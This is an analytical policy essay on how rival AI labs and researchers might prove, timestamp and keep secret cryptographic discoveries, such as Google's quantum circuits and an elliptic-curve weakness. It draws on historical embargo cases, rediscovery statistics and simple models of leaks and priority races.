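Inside this proof, an ordinary test program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs, checked its answers and counted its gates. The program derived the inputs from the circuit so that Google could not pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1 percent of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Errors on a small share of inputs do not matter, because the attack still usually works.

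The headline figures go beyond what Google proved. To get from one addition to a whole attack, the researchers added the known number of gates needed to look up numbers, then multiplied by 28. For the first version this gives (2.7 million + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28, or about 81 million Toffoli gates, which they rounded up to a limit of 90 million. This calculation is standard, and experts can check it. The estimates of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and an attack in about nine minutes depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

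### What people had to trust

Readers could accept the proof without taking Google's word about the circuit, but they had to trust the program that tested it. Seventeen days later, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed Google's checking software and reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, though the circuit used about six million of them. One bug let a malformed instruction run without the program counting it. Another let the circuit erase data in a way that no quantum computer can.

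Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not invalidate its own results. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the code and clear instructions. The episode supports Trail of Bits' conclusion that these proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. A government official with neither kind of expertise is no better able to judge the claims than before.

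The proof also relied on elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues called this a practical irony, because a large quantum computer could forge the proof, though no such computer exists. The problem would be much more serious for the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. If a lab used elliptic curves to prove that it could break them, a sceptic could fairly ask whether it had used the weakness to forge the proof. The lab would need a proof system built on something else, such as hash functions.

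The computation required is another limit. Google could test its circuit on ordinary computers because the circuit does only one small step of the attack. To prove that it had a complete attack, a lab might have to run the whole attack inside the proof software, which is far slower than running it directly. For most findings of this kind, demonstrating the attack by recovering a fresh key would take less computation and be easier for outsiders to understand. For a theorem, a lab could in principle run Lean's checker inside the software to prove that it holds a valid proof, though the longest AI-written proofs might be too large.

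### How long the method stayed secret

The circuits remained secret for about two months. Then Schrottenloher (2026), of the French research institute Inria, published a design with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It uses slightly more qubits and about a tenth fewer gates than Google's smaller version. He released all his code.

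Gidney congratulated him and wrote, "We should just publish openly", according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Gidney explained that his team had already published the core technique in an October 2025 paper, and that announcing a solution drew attention to the problem and revealed that it could be solved. Announcing it also revealed whom to coerce to anyone willing to use force.

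The proof worked, since Schrottenloher's circuits confirmed that Google's figures were realistic, but people could still use those figures as a target. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved, which in this case included the exact number of qubits a rival had to reach. A lab that wants to keep its work secret for longer should prove a vaguer statement or show the proof only to officials.

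### What AI developers have tried

Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow Google's example. Anthropic also had a suitable tool, as it had been using hash commitments for software flaws since April. But the joint statement of December 5, as Anthropic published it, contains no hash or proof and does not mention escrow. Either company may have timestamped its findings privately, which would be sensible and leave no public trace. Google's proof and Anthropic's ledger were both addressed to the public, so neither tests how these methods work between two rivals that share a secret.

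Two labs could combine several of these methods with little effort. Each would timestamp its report before they first spoke. Both would show their reports to one reviewer, who would tell them only whether the findings matched. They would then encrypt the reports, divide the keys among three custodians and set a deadline for release. If the labs needed to convince the public before then, they could break a new cryptographic key supplied by an outsider.

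Even with this plan, a developer could not fully prove that it made a discovery independently, because that depends on what its staff had heard, and hashes and vaults don't record conversations.

| Device | Date | Correctness | Independence | Secrecy of method | Secrecy of the result's existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit | Yes, from the archive's register | No | No | Yes, unless someone opens or steals it | Mostly; the archive knows of a deposit |
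| Hash commitment with timestamp | Yes | No | Some, if made before any contact | Yes, with a random value | Yes, if the lab does not announce it |
| Escrow | Yes, if the custodian records it | Only if an expert reads it first | No | Until release or theft | Yes, outside the custodians and reviewers |
| Time-lock puzzle | Yes, from publication | Not until someone solves it | No | For an uncertain time | No, if the puzzle is public |
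| Public challenge | Date of the solution only | Yes, for the problem solved | No | Usually | No |
| Supervised test | Date of the test only | Yes, if the observers are reliable | Some, if the model repeats the discovery | Usually | Yes, outside the observers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with a timestamp or publication | Yes, for the exact statement, if the software is sound | No | Yes, apart from hints in the statement | Only if shown privately |

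## When a shared secret lasts: what the cases have in common

Timestamps and escrow make it safer for a lab to wait, but they cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery. Rivals have kept some shared secrets for years and lost others within days. The table compares nine cases, including a few where only one side held the secret.

| Case | Who knew | Form of commitment | How long it lasted | What ended it | Treatment of priority | Did the delay achieve its purpose? |
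|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Groups in New York and Paris | A proposal that Paris refused | About a week | Paris published | Journals would have recorded dates | No |
| Plutonium letters, 1941–46 | American physicists, editors and reviewers | Voluntary review before publication | About five years | End of the war | Journal printed the original date | Largely, though the silence alerted a Soviet physicist |
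| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Three chipmakers, later other large companies and finders | Embargo, partly by contract | 216 of 222 planned days | Outsiders studied public patches | Finders published together | Partly; some fixes were faulty or missing |
| Mutual model tests, 2025 | Two labs | Joint exercise, terms not public | Under three months | Planned publication | Not at issue | Yes |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | One company | Google's own decision | About two months after the announcement | A French researcher published a similar design | Hash and zero-knowledge proof | Only briefly |
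| Forced Euler proof, 2026 | Two mathematicians | None | 23 days | A rival was about to publish | Public dispute | Partly; OpenAI overtook them on the larger problem |
| 3-SAT, 2026 | Two labs | None known | Ten days | Both announced on one day | Effectively a tie | Yes |
| Lattice attack, 2026 | Anthropic and many outside cryptographers | Apparent embargo | Two weeks after the briefing | Planned publication, amid rumours | No known rival claim | Partly; experts had an assessment ready, but rumours caused alarm |
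| Elliptic-curve weakness, 2026 | Two labs, officials and a few others | No known promise between the labs | About two months for its existence; the method is still secret | NSA announcement and press reports | Unsettled | Too early to tell |

Whether a secret lasted depended less on how many people knew it than on whether a capable rival outside the arrangement stood to gain by publishing. Two groups failed to agree in 1939, while a much larger community kept the plutonium letters out of print. The Paris group could repeat the New York group's experiments and would get credit for publishing them, and OpenAI was in a similar position in September 2026. During the war, most of the American physicists who might have published had joined the secret work. In 2017, a company that disclosed the secret early would have put its own customers at risk.

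Outsiders also tended to learn that a secret existed before they learned what it was. Flyorov noticed that physics papers were missing, and programmers noticed that the Linux patches were being rushed. Rivals can therefore hope to keep a method secret for much longer than they can conceal that a secret exists.

These cases are a biased sample, so the table cannot show how often such agreements succeed. Nobody can list a secret that rivals kept perfectly, and an embargo that ends quietly on time attracts less attention than a dispute.

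### A model of leaks and rediscovery

A shared secret can end when a holder reveals it or an outsider discovers it. Let L be the combined rate at which holders leak the secret and R the rate at which outsiders discover it. If both rates are constant and leaks and discoveries are independent, the chance that the secret survives for time t is exp(−(L + R)t).

Suppose, for illustration, that L and R are each 0.1 a month. The chance of the secret surviving six months is then exp(−1.2), or about 30 percent, and the average secret lasts five months. A contract between the holders reduces only L. Even if it stopped every leak, the chance of surviving six months would be only exp(−0.6), or about 55 percent.

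The formula also gives the highest rates a plan can tolerate. For an 80 percent chance that a secret lasts six months, the sum of L and R must stay below about 0.037 a month. For the same chance that it lasts four years, until the end of 2030, the sum must stay below 0.005 a month. Labs can lower R as well as L, for example through the model safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

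Independence is the model's weakest assumption. A journalist with one source can use what she knows to persuade a second to talk, and a lab that expects its rival to leak has less reason to stay quiet. A partial leak also raises R, because it tells outsiders where to search. Suppose that after three months somebody reveals which family of encryption is weak, and R triples to 0.3. The chance that the method stays secret for six months then falls from 30 percent to about 17 percent.

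Dependence can also make a larger group less risky than it looks. If ten companies would all speak when the government told them to and otherwise stay silent, an eleventh with the same policy would add almost nothing to the risk. Multiplying one company's leak rate by the number of companies would then greatly overstate L.

The rates also change over time. Outsiders find the easy flaws early, so a secret that has lasted a year is probably a hard one, with a lower R than average. But R rises as AI models improve. A finding that depends on an unusually strong model may stay secret until other models catch up, and then several groups could make it within weeks. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, as some estimate, the formula's constant rate could overstate the chance of rediscovery in the first three months and understate it in the next three.

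### How often outsiders make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961 and argued that they were normal in science. Many others probably go unrecorded, because a researcher who reads that somebody else has solved a problem often abandons it. But a list of such cases cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

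Software flaws allow a better estimate because companies record who reported them. Two American studies from 2017 reached quite different figures. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private team had collected over 14 years. They checked whether anyone else had found the same flaws and made them public. Outsiders did so for 5.76 percent of the flaws remaining in the collection in a typical year, 0.87 percent in a typical 90-day period, and about 40 percent over the 14 years.

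*Taking Stock*, a 2017 Harvard paper by Herr, Schneier and Morris, counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw. It covered serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws with more than one finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
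| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

The two teams disagree largely because they asked different questions. The Harvard team measured how often people searching the same popular products, often for rewards, found the same flaws. The RAND team compared a specialised private group's finds with the public's, and those two groups may have looked for different flaws in different ways. Both estimates probably understate total rediscovery, because neither team could count spies or criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet. The Harvard count also largely stops once a fix is public, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again.

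OpenSSL is the closest of these products to cryptography, but its figure is the least reliable. Its records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other. A software bug also differs from a weakness in mathematics, so neither study directly measures the risk that Anthropic and OpenAI face.

RAND's data can support a higher figure than its headline 5.76 percent. Ablon and Bogart estimated from the 127 exploits with suitable dates that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average, and they judged that a constant-risk model fitted the data best. At that rate, about 13 percent would become public in the first year, more than twice the headline figure. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they use different samples and methods and the lower one is a median across yearly periods. But anyone planning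 a long embargo should be wary of relying on the lower one.

The same data can be used to test the decay formula. With an average life of 6.9 years, the formula predicts that a quarter of the exploits would be gone after 2.0 years and three-quarters after 9.6 years. From the records, Ablon and Bogart estimated 1.5 and 9.5 years. The formula was accurate over the long run but underestimated the early losses.

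RAND's 5.76 percent is about 0.005 per month, and Harvard's figure for Android is about 0.02. If nobody leaked it, a secret would have a 97 percent chance of lasting six months at RAND's rate and an 88 percent chance at Harvard's. The illustrative R of 0.1 is much higher, but it might still be too low for AI labs if the reported one-month gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's elliptic-curve results is typical.

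The choice of estimate affects policy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials reviewing the NSA's secret flaws in good faith would rarely vote to share one. Officials who expect rediscovery within months should vote to share many more.

### Why similar AI models may raise the rate

Ablon and Bogart warned that even deeply buried flaws could often be rediscovered if researchers used the same techniques. AI models may make techniques more alike than ever, because labs train them on much of the same material and use them on the same famous problems.

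Older tools had a milder form of this effect. Herr and colleagues noted that many rediscoveries involve similar or identical tools. They also corrected their first estimate, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported some flaws more than once. They stopped counting these repeats but still counted cases where the system and an outsider found the same flaw. The same distinction is useful for AI. A lab that gets the same answer from two runs of its model makes one decision about secrecy, but a customer who gets that answer from the same model can decide differently.

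The direct evidence that AI raises the rate is mostly the near-ties of 2026, such as the 3-SAT results and the two proofs about unclonable encryption. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because people remember coincidences more readily than cases without one, and Anthropic's lattice attack had no known rival claim when the company published it. In the encryption case, both teams had heard the question at the same talk, which would have made a tie more likely even without AI.

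Labs could measure the effect by giving their models the same 100 unsolved problems and comparing the results through a neutral party. Suppose two models each solved 20. If their successes were unrelated, they would both solve about four of the same problems. If they both solved 15 of the same problems, a lab that solved a problem should put the chance that its rival had solved it too at 75 percent instead of 20. Human teams would also have more than four in common, because some problems are easier than others, so the test should include human teams for comparison.

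### When a lab chooses to wait

A lab that could keep a secret may still prefer to publish. Let B be the value the lab places on delay, q the chance that someone else publishes first, and D the loss from being second. The lab waits if B is greater than qD. With illustrative values of B = 20, q = 0.3 and D = 100, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so the lab publishes.

If a dated commitment preserves a share w of what the lab would otherwise lose, the lab waits when B > q(1 − w)D. In this example, the expected loss is 15 when w = 0.5, so the lab waits. It would also wait at any other w above one-third.

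A longer wait raises q. If R is 0.1 a month, an outsider has about a 45 percent chance of making the discovery within six months. If the outsider would publish at once, the expected loss with w = 0.5 is 22.5, so the lab publishes instead of waiting. A commitment strong enough to make a short embargo worthwhile may therefore be too weak for a long one.

Expectations about the rival also affect q. Suppose q is 0.1 when the rival intends to wait and 0.6 when it intends to publish soon. With B = 20, D = 100 and no dated commitment, each lab will wait if it expects the other to wait, because the expected loss of 10 is less than B, and will publish if it expects the other to publish, because the expected loss of 60 is more than B. Two labs with identical motives could therefore end up either waiting or racing. A believable embargo can move them from racing to waiting even if no court would enforce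 it.

In that example, each lab knows about the other's finding. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) instead models researchers who make breakthroughs privately and choose how long to develop them before publishing. When two researchers are equally able, the model has only one stable pattern of behaviour. When their abilities differ, the faster discoverer also lets ideas mature for longer, presumably because the slower one has more reason to fear that a rival will publish first. If labs behave the same way, the strongest lab may be the easiest to persuade to wait.

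### How much it costs to be second

The best evidence on the size of D comes from biology. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied teams that work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require these teams to deposit their results in a shared database, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before a competitor's version became public.

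The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, but they still received about 44 percent of the total for both. Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34 percent fewer.

Scientists greatly overestimated these risks. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them about a hypothetical paper already with a journal. On average, the scientists put the chance that a competitor would publish first at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the database, and the loss of citations at 59 percent. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of the winner's citations using the scientists' estimates, and 0.6 percent using the measured figures. Someone who believed the higher figure might rush out a paper to avoid a risk that was much smaller than they thought.

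AI labs may have better reasons than the biologists to worry about coming second. A second experiment can confirm the first, but Hill and Stein note that a second paper may attract less attention in theoretical fields such as pure mathematics. Investors and customers may care even less about who came second. A trusted archive had also recorded the biologists' work before the winner's became public, and many labs have no such record.

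The value of a timestamp also depends on who holds it. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than its rival. A timestamp might therefore protect OpenAI's reputation more than a university team's.

Racing also affects the quality of the work. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that more promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams finished them sooner and did them less well. Teams in the most competitive races deposited their results two months faster, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Some journals try to reduce the pressure with "scoop protection", a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a competitor publishes. In the model, this raises w. Leonid Tiokhin, who has modelled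 such policies, said in Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* that they reduce the temptation to rush but are "no panacea".

### The argument that secrecy mostly delays defenders

Critics of secrecy doubt that delay helps much, because the attackers who matter most, such as foreign intelligence agencies, have skilled mathematicians and may already know about a flaw. Most defenders have no such experts and cannot act until somebody tells them. Ozment (2005) found that just under 8 percent of the flaws in a set of Microsoft security bulletins had more than one credited finder, and used this evidence of rediscovery to support policies that press software makers to produce fixes faster.

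Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts part of this argument. She doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside a few labs or one country, and she attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to decades of open criticism. But she supports caution about disclosure when people need time to assess a finding and protect their systems. She objects to slowing the research itself. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her position is common among cryptographers.

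A simple example shows when the critics are right. Suppose users need 24 months to replace a weak system, and start when somebody warns them. Suppose also that attackers who do not know the method at the start learn it only when the lab publishes. The table gives the number of months in which attackers know the method and some users are still unprotected.

| Policy | Attackers do not know at the start | Attackers already know |
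|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 24 months | 24 months |
| Say nothing for 12 months, then publish | 24 months | 36 months |
| Warn users now and publish the method after 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Complete silence has no benefit in this example, because users do nothing with the extra time, and it does harm if attackers already know about the flaw. Warning users while withholding the method is at least as good as the other policies in both columns. Its advantage shrinks if the warning helps attackers find the flaw, and disappears if the warning is so vague that users ignore it.

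The critics therefore have a strong case against hiding which systems need replacing, but a much weaker one against hiding how to attack them. Their argument hardly applies to the plutonium letters, because no warning would have let people protect themselves against an atomic bomb. It applies somewhat to Meltdown, because the embargo left out smaller companies, and most strongly to the elliptic-curve weakness, because users of elliptic-curve cryptography still have only a general warning.

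### Conditions for a stable agreement

An agreement between rivals to keep a discovery secret is most likely to last when they need secrecy for less time than a capable outsider would take to make the same discovery. The chipmakers needed it for only months, but users of elliptic curves would need it for years, so an agreement to hide that weakness until everyone is safe would probably fail even if both labs kept every promise. The labs could more realistically agree to keep the method secret for a limited period while the most important systems change.

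Each lab also needs a timestamped record of its work before it talks to the other. Otherwise the first conversation creates a new reason to publish, as the calls between Buckmaster and OpenAI did. If an outsider publishes the method, the embargo should end for both labs at the same time, or the lab that kept to it most faithfully would be the last to claim credit. None of these terms limits what the labs may sell, so they carry little antitrust risk.

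The agreement also needs regular reviews, because R will probably rise as models improve. Every month or two, a small cleared team at each lab could try to repeat the discovery with the models the lab already sells, running them on isolated computers with only public information. If a model succeeds, any customer might find the weakness too, so the labs should shorten the embargo and tell the people who run the affected systems how little time they have.
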